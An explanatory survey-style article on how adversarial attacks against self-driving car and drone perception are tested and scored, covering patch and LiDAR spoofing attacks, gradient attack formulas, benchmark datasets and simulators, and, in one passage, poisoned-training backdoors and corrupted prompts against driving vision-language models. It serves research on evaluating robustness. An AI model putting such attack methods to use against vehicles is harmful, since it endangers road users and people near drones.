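# How adversarial robustness is tested in self-driving cars and drones: datasets, simulators and physical testbeds

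## What is attacked and how success is measured

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine keeps working correctly while someone tries to make it fail. Attacks on self-driving cars and drones usually target the sensors and the machine-learning models that interpret their readings. A printed patch on a stop sign can make a camera-based detector miss the sign, and false satellite signals can shift a drone's estimate of its position. Researchers measure the effects using recorded data, rendered scenes, simulators, research vehicles, and cars and drones sold to the public. These methods often give conflicting results. An attack can fool an object detector in most frames of a video without changing how the car drives, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows what the researchers attacked and what they counted.

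The dispute over how seriously to take these attacks is as old as the field. In 2017 Lu and colleagues argued in a workshop paper that adversarial examples, inputs altered so as to cause a model error, gave no cause for worry in the object detection of autonomous vehicles. Two papers demonstrated physical attacks on camera detectors the following year. Five years on, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, collected 53 papers on the security of AI in driving systems. (The abbreviation stands for "systematization of knowledge", the security field's name for a survey that sorts a body of work, and several other surveys carry it too.)

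### The driving stack and its counterpart in drones

The driving stack is the software that turns sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration. The data typically comes from cameras, radar, LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses), a satellite navigation receiver and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which senses acceleration and rotation. In a modular stack, perception finds and tracks objects around the car, and localization works out where the car is. Prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning picks a path, and control converts the path into commands to the wheels and brakes.

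In 2022, Shen and colleagues found that modular designs dominated in industry. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, describe a shift since then towards end-to-end systems, in which one trained network maps sensor readings directly to controls or a trajectory. An end-to-end system may have no separate object detector to score, so the natural thing to measure is the driving itself.

Stacks also differ in how much they do without a human. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must keep watching. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within a limited set of conditions.

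A drone has the same modules arranged around two loops. The inner loop keeps the aircraft stable by reading the IMU and correcting the motors, and the outer loop handles perception, decisions and navigation. In PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, the low-level controllers run at about 400 cycles a second and the high-level ones at 100 to 250, according to Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*. False IMU readings can destabilise a drone and bring it down, whereas a false position can lead it into a no-fly zone and force it to land. Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, treat these as separate attack paths. A car can often brake to a stop when its software makes an error, but a quadrotor in flight cannot, so it has much less time to recover from an inner-loop error.

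### How a misread stop sign can come to nothing

A patch that makes the detector miss a stop sign may have no effect if the car's map already marks the stop. Zhang and colleagues list sign attacks as effective only where the car has no such map data. Similarly, when an attack hides an obstacle from one sensor, another may still detect it. For example, an object missing from the LiDAR data can remain in the camera image, and sensor fusion, which combines the two, may keep it.

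The tracker links detections across frames into a track, a running record of one object's position and velocity, and a filter predicts where the object should appear next. The tracker creates a track after H consecutive frames with a detection and deletes it after R frames without a match. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) works through the recommended values, which are 0.2 times the frame rate for H and 2 times the frame rate for R. For a camera running at 30 frames a second, H is 6 and R is 60. An attack that only hides the sign must therefore hide it for two seconds without a break before the tracker deletes the track.

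Hiding the sign for 60 frames in a row is hard. If frames were independent, an attack that hid the sign in 98% of them would hide it throughout a given run of 60 with probability 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. At 70%, the chance is about one in two billion. These figures overstate the difficulty because real misses cluster, since neighbouring frames share the same distance, angle and light. But they show why an attack with a fairly high frame-level success rate can still leave the track intact.

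To make a car run a stop sign, an attack must hide the sign before the car reaches its last chance to brake. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) put the braking distance for a car travelling at 30 mph at around 15 metres. They found that under one published attack, the detector still reported the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. The tracker had therefore registered the sign while the car could still stop, and later misses came too late to matter. They simulated five pairings of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, and no car crossed the stop line, although frame-level success reached 71.2% for one pairing. However, their simulation dropped detections at random, at the rate measured for each distance range, which scatters the misses more than real footage would and makes long gaps rarer.

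Control and vehicle dynamics come last. A heavy car has little time to slow down if a false obstacle appears for only a frame or two, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the obstacle must persist over several frames to trigger unnecessary braking.

Later modules can also make an error worse. Jia and colleagues designed an attack that slightly shifts a detected object's box instead of erasing it, which gives the existing track a false velocity. On 20 recorded driving clips, attacking three frames succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most 25% for attacks that only targeted detection. The false track could then persist for up to R frames, where R is how long the tracker keeps a track that no detection matches. The test covered only detection and tracking on recordings, so it showed that the attack can corrupt a track but not that it can cause a crash.

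### Attacks and ordinary disturbances

A physical attack changes objects in the world to cause an error in a machine's perception. It may alter an object's surface, as with a patch on a sign, or its shape or position. A sensor attack sends a signal directly to the sensor, such as laser light into a LiDAR or false satellite signals to a receiver. Of the attacks Shen and colleagues surveyed, 63.0% were physical and 27.8% were sensor attacks. Most of the rest needed access to the vehicle's software or training data.

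An attacker can also cause errors just by driving, without altering any object or sensor. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks in which another car follows a path chosen to mislead the victim's prediction module, while the victim's perception still works correctly. These attacks require precise driving, and keeping the prediction wrong over six frames was much harder than making it wrong in one.

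Natural corruptions are disturbances nobody designed, such as fog, blur or sensor noise. They differ from attacks more in intent than in optics. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) cites an experiment in which sunlight reflected from a mirror made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. The sun can produce a similar glare without a mirror. The difference matters for testing because an attacker searches for the worst case, so a system that performs well on average in fog can still fail badly under a deliberate attack.

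Some studies alter the pixels of a digital image directly, which someone at the roadside cannot do. Shen and colleagues excluded such work from their survey unless it included a justification of the attack's feasibility for driving.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the target model, including its parameters, and can calculate which input changes will degrade its performance most. In a black-box attack the attacker has no access to the model's internals. A transfer attack is a black-box attack designed on one model, the surrogate, and used on another in the hope that both make the same mistakes. In a grey-box attack the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its learned weights.

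Shen and colleagues classed 66.7% of the attacks as white-box, 24.1% as grey-box and 9.3% as black-box. In a newer survey of 48 papers, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, found that black-box attacks were largely confined to cameras, while LiDAR and radar work tended to rely on white-box assumptions. A successful white-box attack shows that a weakness exists, but it is weaker evidence that a stranger could exploit it in a car whose software is secret. A failed transfer attack is also weak evidence that the target is robust, because the attack may have failed due to a poor surrogate.

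An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Testing a defence without adaptive attacks can show only that it stops attackers who don't know about it.

### Component or system, open or closed loop

A component-level test scores one part of the system by itself, usually the object detector. A system-level test scores what the whole vehicle does, such as whether it runs a stop sign or crashes.

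Tests also differ in whether the system's output affects what it sees next. In an open-loop test, typically a recorded drive played through a detector, the inputs are fixed. In a closed-loop test, each action changes the vehicle's position and so its next observations. This feedback can help the car recover from an error or make the error worse. A car that slows down gains extra frames in which to detect a sign, while one that drifts out of its lane starts to get camera views unlike those in its training data.

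Most component-level tests are open-loop and most system-level tests are closed-loop, but there are exceptions. For example, researchers can test a complete stack open-loop by running it on a recording and inspecting the braking commands it issues. This shows what the car would have tried to do at each recorded moment, but not what would have happened next. Closed-loop tests in a simulator have a different problem, the reality gap, which is the difference between what happens in a simulated test and in the corresponding physical one.

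### The standard measures

The attack success rate is the share of trials or frames in which the attack has its intended effect. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, counted frames:

$$f_{succ} = \frac{N_{succ}}{N_{all}} \times 100\%$$

Here N_all is the number of frames in a video, and N_succ is the number in which the attack fools the detector. N_succ depends on the detector's threshold, the confidence score above which it reports an object. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) gives a threshold of 0.5 for a car filmed from a constant four metres. A higher threshold would turn some detections into misses and raise the attack's success rate, even if the attack stayed the same.

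Other papers count whole attempts. *ControlLoc* (2024), a paper on another track-hijacking attack, reports that 98.1% of attempts succeeded on average and that the successful ones took an average of 2.8 frames.

A frame-wise rate can be very misleading without a clean baseline. Wang and colleagues' figure of 71.2% is an average over nine distance ranges between 4 and 45 metres, but the detector, an older model called YOLOv2, also missed the unaltered sign in every frame beyond 20 metres. Averaging their detection rates for the clean sign in the same way gives a miss rate of 66.4%, so the patch added about five percentage points. Its effect was large only at very close range. Detection fell from 100% to 58.2% at 4 to 5 metres, by which point a car at normal speed should already have been braking for some time.

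Because trackers forgive scattered misses, Zhao and colleagues also proposed the best rate over n consecutive frames. Let m_k be 1 if the attack succeeds in frame k and 0 if it fails:

$$f_{succ}^{\max(n)} = \max_i \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=i}^{i+n-1} m_k \times 100\%$$

The measure originally used n = 100 frames, but Shen and colleagues cut this to 50 because most of their simulated approaches to a stop sign ended within 100 frames. The measure is closer to what a tracker responds to, but it counts only the attacker's best stretch of frames and doesn't account for where on the road that stretch falls.

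System-level measures count runs:

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{N_{violation}}{N_{total}} \qquad \text{collision rate} = \frac{N_{collision}}{N_{total}}$$

A stop-sign violation means that the car crosses the stop line. Because a car may cross the line and still stop, Shen and colleagues also record the stopping rate and the distance past the line. Runs are expensive, so the totals are often small. If there are no violations in ten runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Tests on production cars must also be adjusted because some commercial systems remember a sign after recognising it.

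Simulator studies often use a composite driving score. Sahu and colleagues multiply the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes 80% of its route but hits one pedestrian and runs one red light scores 80 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 28, the same as a car that commits no infractions but gets stuck after 28% of the route. Safety evaluations therefore need to list infractions separately.

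### Ten frames, several verdicts

Take ten frames from one approach to a stop sign, with M for a frame in which the detector misses the sign and D for one in which it detects it:

M M M D M M M D M D

In this example, the tracker already has a track for the sign when the sequence begins, and it deletes a track after four consecutive frames without a match (R = 4, chosen for brevity).

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
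|---|---|---|
| Frame-wise attack success rate | 7 misses in 10 frames | 70% |
| Best rate over 3 consecutive frames | frames 1–3, all missed | 100% |
| Best rate over 5 consecutive frames | frames 1–5, four missed | 80% |
| Violation rate | longest gap is 3 frames, the track survives, the car stops | 0 of 1 run |

If frame 4 changes from D to M, the frame-wise rate rises only from 70% to 80%, but the system-level result reverses. The first gap grows to seven frames, and the tracker drops the sign. If the tracker needs two detections in a row to start a new track (H = 2), it doesn't pick up the sign again within these ten frames, and the car may drive through.

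### What researchers have actually measured

Shen and colleagues found that 90.5% of the 63 entries drawn from their 53 papers included a component-level test and 25.4% (16 entries) a system-level one; some included both. For attacks on camera object detection, the most studied target, the system-level share was 7.4%. Cost explains much of the shortage of system-level tests, since they estimated that one suitable research vehicle costs $250,000. In response, they built a simulation platform called PASS. When they tested three stop-sign attacks on it, the attacks fooled the detector but mostly failed to make the car run the sign.

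Drone research did much better in the same comparison, with a system-level test for every attack work in a 2021 survey of commercial drone security by Nassi and colleagues. The comparison somewhat favors drone research, because 53.8% of those attacks went through software or communication links, against 11.1% of the attacks on driving systems, and the obvious way to judge an attack on a drone's radio link is to watch what the drone does.

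These numbers describe the literature up to about 2021. Later surveys categorise the field differently and do not directly update the split. Zhang and colleagues, covering 121 papers from 2015 to 2025, found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localization were tested on a system with sensor fusion. Khan and colleagues found that most of their 48 papers, published from 2019 to 2025, tested attacks on datasets or in simulation, and only a subset did so physically. They list no simulator for more than half of the papers. Neither count directly measures system-level testing, but both suggest that the practice Shen and colleagues criticised continued after their survey.

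The table below groups the main kinds of test by which parts are real. Studies often combine two or more kinds.

| Kind of test | Scene and attack | Sensor readings | Software under test | Vehicle motion | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving or aerial data | Real scene, attack usually added digitally | Real, recorded, then altered | Usually one component | Real, recorded, fixed | Open |
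| Photographs or video of printed attacks | Real | Real, often from a phone camera | Usually one component | Real, but not steered by the software | Open |
| Rendered scenes | Simulated | Simulated | Usually one component | None, or scripted | Open |
| Closed-loop driving or flight simulator | Simulated | Simulated | Real stack, autopilot or end-to-end model | Simulated | Closed |
| Mixed setup | Part real, part simulated | Real or simulated | Real, often on vehicle hardware | Real or simulated | Usually closed |
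| Small-scale car | Real, at reduced size | Real, from simpler sensors | Real, often simplified | Real, at low speed | Closed |
| Research car or research drone | Real | Real | Real, open to inspection | Real | Usually closed |
| Car or drone on sale | Real | Real, from the maker's sensors | Real, usually closed to inspection | Real | Usually closed |

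## Recorded driving data and photographs of printed attacks

Most studies of attacks on perception start from data collected for another purpose. Companies and universities drive sensor-equipped cars through cities, label the objects in the recordings and publish the data. A researcher can then add an attack to thousands of scenes and count the detector's errors without needing a test car. Other groups can repeat the test on identical inputs.

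### The datasets

Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, call KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset the most widely used datasets in the field. Studies of sign attacks also use collections of sign images and COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. COCO is relevant because many ready-made detectors were trained on it and "stop sign" is one of its classes. Drone studies use aerial datasets.

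| Dataset | Sensors | Size | Labels | Place | Attacks tested on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Front cameras, LiDAR | 7,481 training and validation frames, 7,518 test frames | 3D boxes, only in front of the car | Karlsruhe, Germany | False points in LiDAR scans |
| nuScenes | Six cameras, 32-beam LiDAR, radar | 1,000 scenes of about 20 seconds | 3D boxes every half second, 10 classes in the detection test | Boston and Singapore | LiDAR points added, removed or moved; altered video |
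| Waymo Open Dataset | Cameras, 64-beam LiDAR | 798 training and 202 validation scenes | 3D boxes | US cities | LiDAR points added, removed or moved |
| BDD100K | One camera | 100,000 videos of about 40 seconds | Boxes, lanes, drivable area | Mainly New York and the San Francisco Bay Area | Altered video |
| Cityscapes | Stereo camera | 5,000 finely and 20,000 coarsely labelled images | A class for every pixel | 50 cities, mostly German | Patches against models that label every pixel |
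| Mapillary Vistas | Various cameras | 20,000 images | 124 object categories | Worldwide | Patches on signs |
| COCO | Various cameras | Over 100,000 labelled photographs | Boxes and outlines, 80 classes | Photographs from the internet | Patches pasted anywhere in the image |
| GTSRB | Camera | Over 50,000 images of single signs | 43 sign classes | Germany | Stickers and shadows on signs |
| LISA | Camera | 7,855 signs in 6,610 frames | 47 sign types | California | Stickers and shadows on signs |
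| ARTS | Camera | Tens of thousands of signs | US sign types | Vermont | Attacks on sign recognition |

Researchers added every attack in the last column after the recordings were made, and the datasets contain no real attacks for comparison. Results also depend on where the data was recorded. GTSRB contains only German signs, so the error rate of a classifier trained on it is poor evidence about a car in California.

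### How an attack gets into a recording

The simplest method changes pixels. The researcher runs the model on an image, calculates how its error responds to each pixel, and nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Here x is the image, L is the model's error and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, pulls back any pixel that has moved by more than ε. The limit keeps the change faint but doesn't ensure that it can be made in the physical world. The attacker would need access to the camera feed and, for most attacks of this kind, a new change for every frame. *UniAda* (2026) removes only the second requirement, by computing one change that works on all images. This change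 disturbs both steering and acceleration in three end-to-end models.

Pasting a patch comes closer to a physical attack, if the researcher does it carefully. Many studies put a flat, fully lit square at a random place in the image. The REAP benchmark of Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, fits the patch to each sign instead. Software traces the sign's outline and finds four reference points on it, such as corners, which determine how to warp the patch to the sign's angle and distance. The second step adjusts the light:

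$$P_{\text{relit}} = \alpha P + \beta$$

P is a pixel value of the patch, β sets the brightness and α sets the contrast. β is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values, and α is the 80th percentile minus the 20th. For a sign in shade, the 20th and 80th percentiles might be 0.15 and 0.55 on a scale from black (0) to white (1). Then α is 0.40, and the white parts of the patch appear at 0.55 instead of 1.

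To check the method, Hingun and colleagues photographed 44 pairs of real signs, with and without a patch, and rendered the patch onto the clean photographs. The full perspective warp placed the corners about a third more accurately than shifting and scaling alone. The method accounts for the sign's position, angle and overall brightness, but not for motion blur or uneven shadows across the sign. It also assumes one standard size for each type of sign, although US stop signs can be 24, 36 or 48 inches wide.

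A LiDAR scan is a list of points in space, and an attack can add, remove or move them. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, do all three to nuScenes and Waymo scans. Software can put a point anywhere, but a real scanner sends pulses in set directions and times the echoes, so a false echo can only create a point along one of those directions. A solid object also blocks the pulses, which leaves a gap in the scan behind it. If a researcher inserts a false car and leaves the points behind it in place, the scan is not one that a real car at that spot would have produced. Equipment that sends false echoes can also create only a limited number of points, over a limited angle. An attack without these limits shows that the detector has a weakness, but not that anyone could exploit it from the roadside.

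Gupta and Passerone describe the "frustum attack" by Hallyburton and colleagues, which keeps the false LiDAR points consistent with the camera image to get past sensor fusion.

### Patches on 14,651 real signs

REAP covers 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs from Mapillary Vistas. Hingun and colleagues made one patch for each of the 100 most common sign classes, using five photographs set aside for each class and full knowledge of the detector. They argue that a patch that works on every sign in a class is a more realistic threat than one computed for a single photograph. The table gives the percentage of signs that each detector missed or misclassified. The detectors in the last three rows were trained on patched signs, a defence known as adversarial training.

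| Detector | No patch | One 10×10 inch patch | One 10×20 inch patch | Two 10×20 inch patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 4.3 | 15.4 | 22.4 | 50.0 |
| YOLOF | 18.5 | 33.7 | 42.7 | 72.8 |
| DINO | 14.1 | 32.0 | 35.4 | 62.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 3.1 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 13.9 |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 21.0 | 22.5 | 27.1 | 57.7 |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 9.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

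The smallest patch raised the undefended detectors' error by 11 to 18 percentage points. Hingun and colleagues conclude that patch attacks may be a smaller threat than researchers had believed. That seems right for small patches. The two large patches fooled the undefended detectors on at least half of the signs, but they would cover over a third of the face of a 36-inch stop sign, so it's unclear how much of the effect comes from the pattern and how much from hiding the sign.

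In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) pasted adversarial patches, and plain ones as a control, onto objects in COCO photographs. The YOLOv5 detector's mean average precision (mAP), an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 100, was 53.8 with white patches and 23.6 with adversarial ones. The adversarial pattern therefore lowered mAP by about 30 points beyond the effect of covering the objects. They also printed their patches and filmed them in real scenes, but they report those tests through pictures and give no success rates.

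The most useful result in REAP may be its comparison with a cruder method. Hingun and colleagues repeated the test with drawn signs pasted onto street backgrounds, as many earlier studies did, using a simpler version of the benchmark that sorts signs into 11 groups by shape and size. With the smallest patch, the attack success rate against Faster R-CNN was 73.1% on drawn signs and 39.2% on real ones. For YOLOF, the rates were 88.6% and 38.9%. The types of sign that were easiest to attack also differed between the two methods, so researchers can't simply scale the cruder figures down. Lighting explained more of the gap than perspective did. When Hingun and colleagues left out the relighting step, the success rate rose by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN.

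Oddly, the defended DINO did better with patches than without. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to some of the patches used in training. A stronger attack, with a separate patch for every sign, still succeeded only 2.7% of the time on the simpler benchmark, and they tentatively conclude that the defence works.

These percentages are not the chance that a car misses a sign. A car's tracker responds differently depending on how missed detections cluster as the car approaches a sign, and REAP's photographs don't show this clustering because they come from different roads.

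### Printed patches in 1,011 photographs

For *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) printed 60 adversarial patches about 10 inches across, and 20 volunteers took 1,011 photographs of them with their phones in public places, indoors and outdoors. Each patch is meant to make one of three COCO-trained detectors report an object that isn't there, such as a person or a suitcase. A photograph counts as a success if the detector reports, with more than 30% confidence, an object that overlaps the patch.

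Before printing the patches, Braunegg and colleagues pasted them into COCO photographs. The table compares results for the pasted and printed patches in white-box attacks, where each patch is tested on the detector used to make it.

| Detector | Any false object, pasted | Any false object, photographed | Intended object, pasted | Intended object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 89% | 43% | 50% | 17% |
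| SSD | 70% | 20% | 23% | 6% |
| RetinaNet | 78% | 29% | 39% | 3% |

Some of the drop could be due to patch size, since the photographed patches typically took up about 2% of the image and the pasted ones 5 to 25%, and bigger patches work better. Braunegg and colleagues also break the results down by size. Among Faster R-CNN patches that filled less than a tenth of the image, the intended object was detected in 7% of pasted cases and 15% of photographed ones, so for this detector size could explain the whole drop in that measure. A false object of any kind was detected in 80% of the small pasted cases and 41% of the photographed ones. The photographed patches were still smaller on average within this group, so how much printing and photographing a patch weakens it remains uncertain.

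Transfer attacks did worse. Patches designed on RetinaNet made Faster R-CNN report the intended object in 14% of pasted images and 1% of photographs.

The rates for "any false object" are also hard to interpret because APRICOT has no control photographs of harmless cards in bright colours. Detectors often labelled square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts, and they might sometimes do the same with a harmless card. The rates for the intended object are lower, but they are better evidence that the adversarial pattern worked.

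Researchers can't adapt APRICOT's patches to new models or defences, because the patches exist only as photographs from the summer of 2019. Against a newer detector, each patch is a transfer attack from an older surrogate. The fixed patches also limit tests of defences. Braunegg and colleagues trained a model to find patches, and it detected those in APRICOT with an average precision of 94.3%. A version trained on squares and circles of random noise reached 93.6%. Both had probably learned to spot bright, busy texture, which Braunegg and colleagues expect a clever attacker could avoid. *Segment and Complete* (2021) later added exact outlines of the patches to the dataset, which makes it more useful for testing defences that cut the patch out, but the attacks stayed the same. With REAP, researchers can design a new patch against each new defence.

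### Why a good score in fog is not resistance to attack

KITTI-C and nuScenes-C test models on copies of the KITTI and nuScenes validation sets altered with natural corruptions. Dong and colleagues defined 27 types of corruption, including snow, fog, sensor noise, fast-moving objects and misaligned sensors, each at five severity levels. KITTI-C uses 24 of them because KITTI lacks the data needed for the rest. Researchers still used both benchmarks in 2026, for example in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*.

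On nuScenes-C, the best detector combined cameras and LiDAR. Its mAP averaged 61.0 across all corruptions, against 68.5 on clean data. Camera-only detectors lost more than 40% of their clean score. Among LiDAR detectors, simulated snow reduced SECOND's accuracy by 36% on KITTI-C but CenterPoint's by only 6% on nuScenes-C. Dong and colleagues attribute the milder effect of weather on nuScenes-C to the bad weather already in the nuScenes training data, although the two benchmarks simulate snow differently.

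These benchmarks score an average over corruption types c and severities s, while a test against an attacker looks for a minimum:

$$\text{corruption score} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} AP_{c,s} \qquad\quad \text{score under attack} = \min_{\delta \in \Delta} AP(x+\delta)$$

AP is the detector's accuracy, C is the set of corruption types and Δ is the set of changes δ that the attacker can make to the input x. Random noise almost never produces the inputs that give the minimum.

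Two LiDAR detectors, CenterPoint and PointPillars, were tested both on nuScenes-C and against the attacks in Chandorkar and colleagues' study. The table shows how much of its clean accuracy each detector lost on nuScenes data.

| Disturbance | CenterPoint | PointPillars |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all corruptions (Dong and colleagues) | 16% | 15% |
| Points shifted at random, Gaussian noise (Dong and colleagues) | 23% | 30% |
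| Points shifted by a white-box attack (Chandorkar and colleagues) | 66% | 10% |
| Points added by a white-box attack (Chandorkar and colleagues) | 4% | 85% |

The two detectors are about equally robust on the corruption average, though PointPillars looks slightly weaker under random shifts. When an attacker chooses the shifts, CenterPoint loses two thirds of its accuracy and PointPillars a tenth. When the attacker adds points instead, PointPillars loses more. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the corruption figures cover ten classes of object and the attack figures only cars, the two groups trained PointPillars separately, and the random and chosen shifts weren't matched in size. Even so, nobody could have predicted the attack results from the corruption average and the random-shift results.

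This is probably because the detectors divide up space differently. PointPillars sorts points into tall vertical columns. A small shift usually leaves a point in its column, but an added point can change the column's summary. CenterPoint uses small boxes and depends more on exact positions.

Chandorkar and colleagues also tried one black-box attack, which typically reduced the detectors' accuracy by less than 2.6%. They take this as evidence that the models resist black-box attacks in general, but the failure of a single search method is weak support for that claim.

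Some benchmarks now include both natural disturbances and attacks. *RESBev* (2026) tests its model on fog, snow and darkness, as well as on FGSM, PGD and a third attack absent from its training. Training against attacks may also help in bad weather. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that its adversarially trained driving model made smaller path errors under frost, snow and noise. This does not show that training on bad weather protects against attacks.

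### Planned paths and written answers

A model that outputs a path needs a different score from a detector. Researchers usually compare its predicted positions with those the recorded driver actually reached. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance over all H steps of the prediction, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last one:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert \qquad\quad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{p}_H - p_H \rVert$$

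In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained three path models on recorded intersection drives in Ingolstadt, Germany, then ran them on live data in an Audi Q8. The test was open-loop because the predictions never reached the car's controls. Without an attack, all three models had errors below 0.08 metres. FGSM raised the final error by 1.8 to 2.9 metres and PGD by nearly 8 metres in the worst case.

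However, the attack changed the 97 numbers that summarise the car's motion, the lane and the ten nearest road users, rather than the scene or the sensor data, so an attacker would already need access to the car's software. Each number could change by up to 0.05, whatever its unit. That moves another car by only 5 centimetres, but if lane curvature is in the usual unit, it can turn a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. Some of the 8 metres may come from false bends like this, which a model would be right to follow given its input.

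Attacks on vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, are harder to score. In *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026) altered the pixels of 800 BDD100K videos and 85 nuScenes scenes, using other models as surrogates. They report success on 71% of the BDD100K videos for Video-LLaVA, 84.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and 46.2% for Dolphins, a model built for driving. On nuScenes the rates were 83%, 96.5% and 47.1%.

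Bin Jahlan and colleagues count an attack as a success if it changes the wording of the model's description enough. They take the number of words shared by the descriptions before and after the attack, divide it by the number of distinct words across both, and count any result below 0.5 as a success. By this rule, changing "the car slows for a pedestrian" to "the vehicle brakes for a person" would probably be a success, although the meaning is the same. Changing "the light is red" to "the light is green" would be a failure, since three of the five distinct words match. Some of the changes did matter. In one example, Dolphins first described a car that drove forward and stopped, but after the attack it described only a car driving forward. The success rates don't show how often such changes happened. The team also didn't run the models twice on the same unaltered video to see how much the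 wording varies without an attack.

Some VLMs are supposed to output a path as text, and under attack they may produce nothing usable. Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, point out that the usual metrics leave such outputs out, so a model can improve its average by failing on the hardest frames. Their benchmark, RoboDriveBench, uses nuScenes scenes with six kinds of sensor corruption and five kinds of corrupted text prompt, only one of which represents a malicious attack. They multiply the relative rise in error by a penalty:

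$$\text{MCL2} = \frac{\text{error when corrupted}}{\text{error when clean}} \times \left(1 + \frac{\text{invalid outputs}}{\text{all outputs}}\right)$$

If a model gives no valid path for half of the frames and its error on the rest stays the same, it scores 1.5 instead of 1. This penalty is better than ignoring the failures, but it can at most double the score, which seems lenient when the car has no path to follow. Liao and colleagues found that VLM-based systems withstood most sensor corruptions better than driving models without language, but were vulnerable to corrupted prompts.

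In question-and-answer datasets, models give answers instead of free-form paths. DriveLM-nuScenes adds questions about perception, prediction and planning to nuScenes frames. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses it to test models whose training data an attacker has poisoned so that a trigger, such as graffiti, produces an answer the attacker chose. The success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce this answer. This is easier to interpret than a change in wording, but the attack requires access to the training data, and a wrong answer doesn't show that the car would drive incorrectly.

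### What would have happened next

Suppose an attack turns a car's heading by 2° for one second at 15 metres per second, which moves the car half a metre to one side. On the road, the next camera image would show the lane off-centre, and one driving model might steer back while another might drift further. In a recording, the next image still comes from the original driver's path, so the error doesn't carry over to the next frame. If both models made the same first error, they get the same score, even if only one would have recovered on the road.

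Tests on recorded driving data can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is, because the recorded view doesn't change when the model steers differently. A brief error counts fully even if the car would have corrected it, and the test won't show a crash that a small error would have caused a few seconds later. Researchers need a simulator or a scene rebuilt from photographs to show the model the view from its new position.

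Collision rates on nuScenes measure how often a car's planned path overlaps with the recorded positions of other vehicles. Because the traffic is recorded, other road users don't react to what the car does. *FocalAD* (2025) reports that the end-to-end model VAD had a lower collision rate than UniAD on ordinary nuScenes scenes, at 0.26% against 0.63%. On Adv-nuSc, a version with aggressive traffic, VAD's rate was higher, at 7.05% against 3.95%.

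*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) ran the same two models in closed loop, with other cars that drove aggressively. At one intersection, VAD took no evasive action and hit the other car. UniAD planned an evasive path but still crashed. An open-loop test scores only the planned path, so it might have counted UniAD's plan as a successful escape.

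## Rendered scenes for testing perception

In a rendered scene, a computer draws the image from a 3D model. A researcher can show the same object with and without the attack, then change only the distance, the camera angle, the weather or the light. With photographs, testing whether a patch still works ten metres further back or after sunset requires taking new ones, and by then the clouds and the traffic have changed. Tests with rendered scenes are usually open-loop, because the camera follows a path set in advance.

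### From a scene to a score

Most of the scenes come from CARLA, a driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. Each scene consists of 3D models of roads, buildings and vehicles, plus settings for the sun and weather. Researchers change one object's shape or, far more often, its texture, which is the flat image wrapped around the model. A UV map records which point of the image goes on which point of the surface.

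The renderer computes which surfaces are visible and how much light each one reflects. A camera model turns the result into pixels for a given position, lens and resolution. The researcher then runs the detector on the image and compares its bounding boxes with the true ones, which the simulator supplies without hand labelling.

As a shortcut, many studies paste the patch onto the finished image. *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of placing a patch on a shaded pavement. The pasted patch had no shadow on it. A version with corrected colours blended in better but still looked slightly wrong. When CARLA rendered the patch as part of the scene, the patch had the same shadows and reflections as its surroundings.

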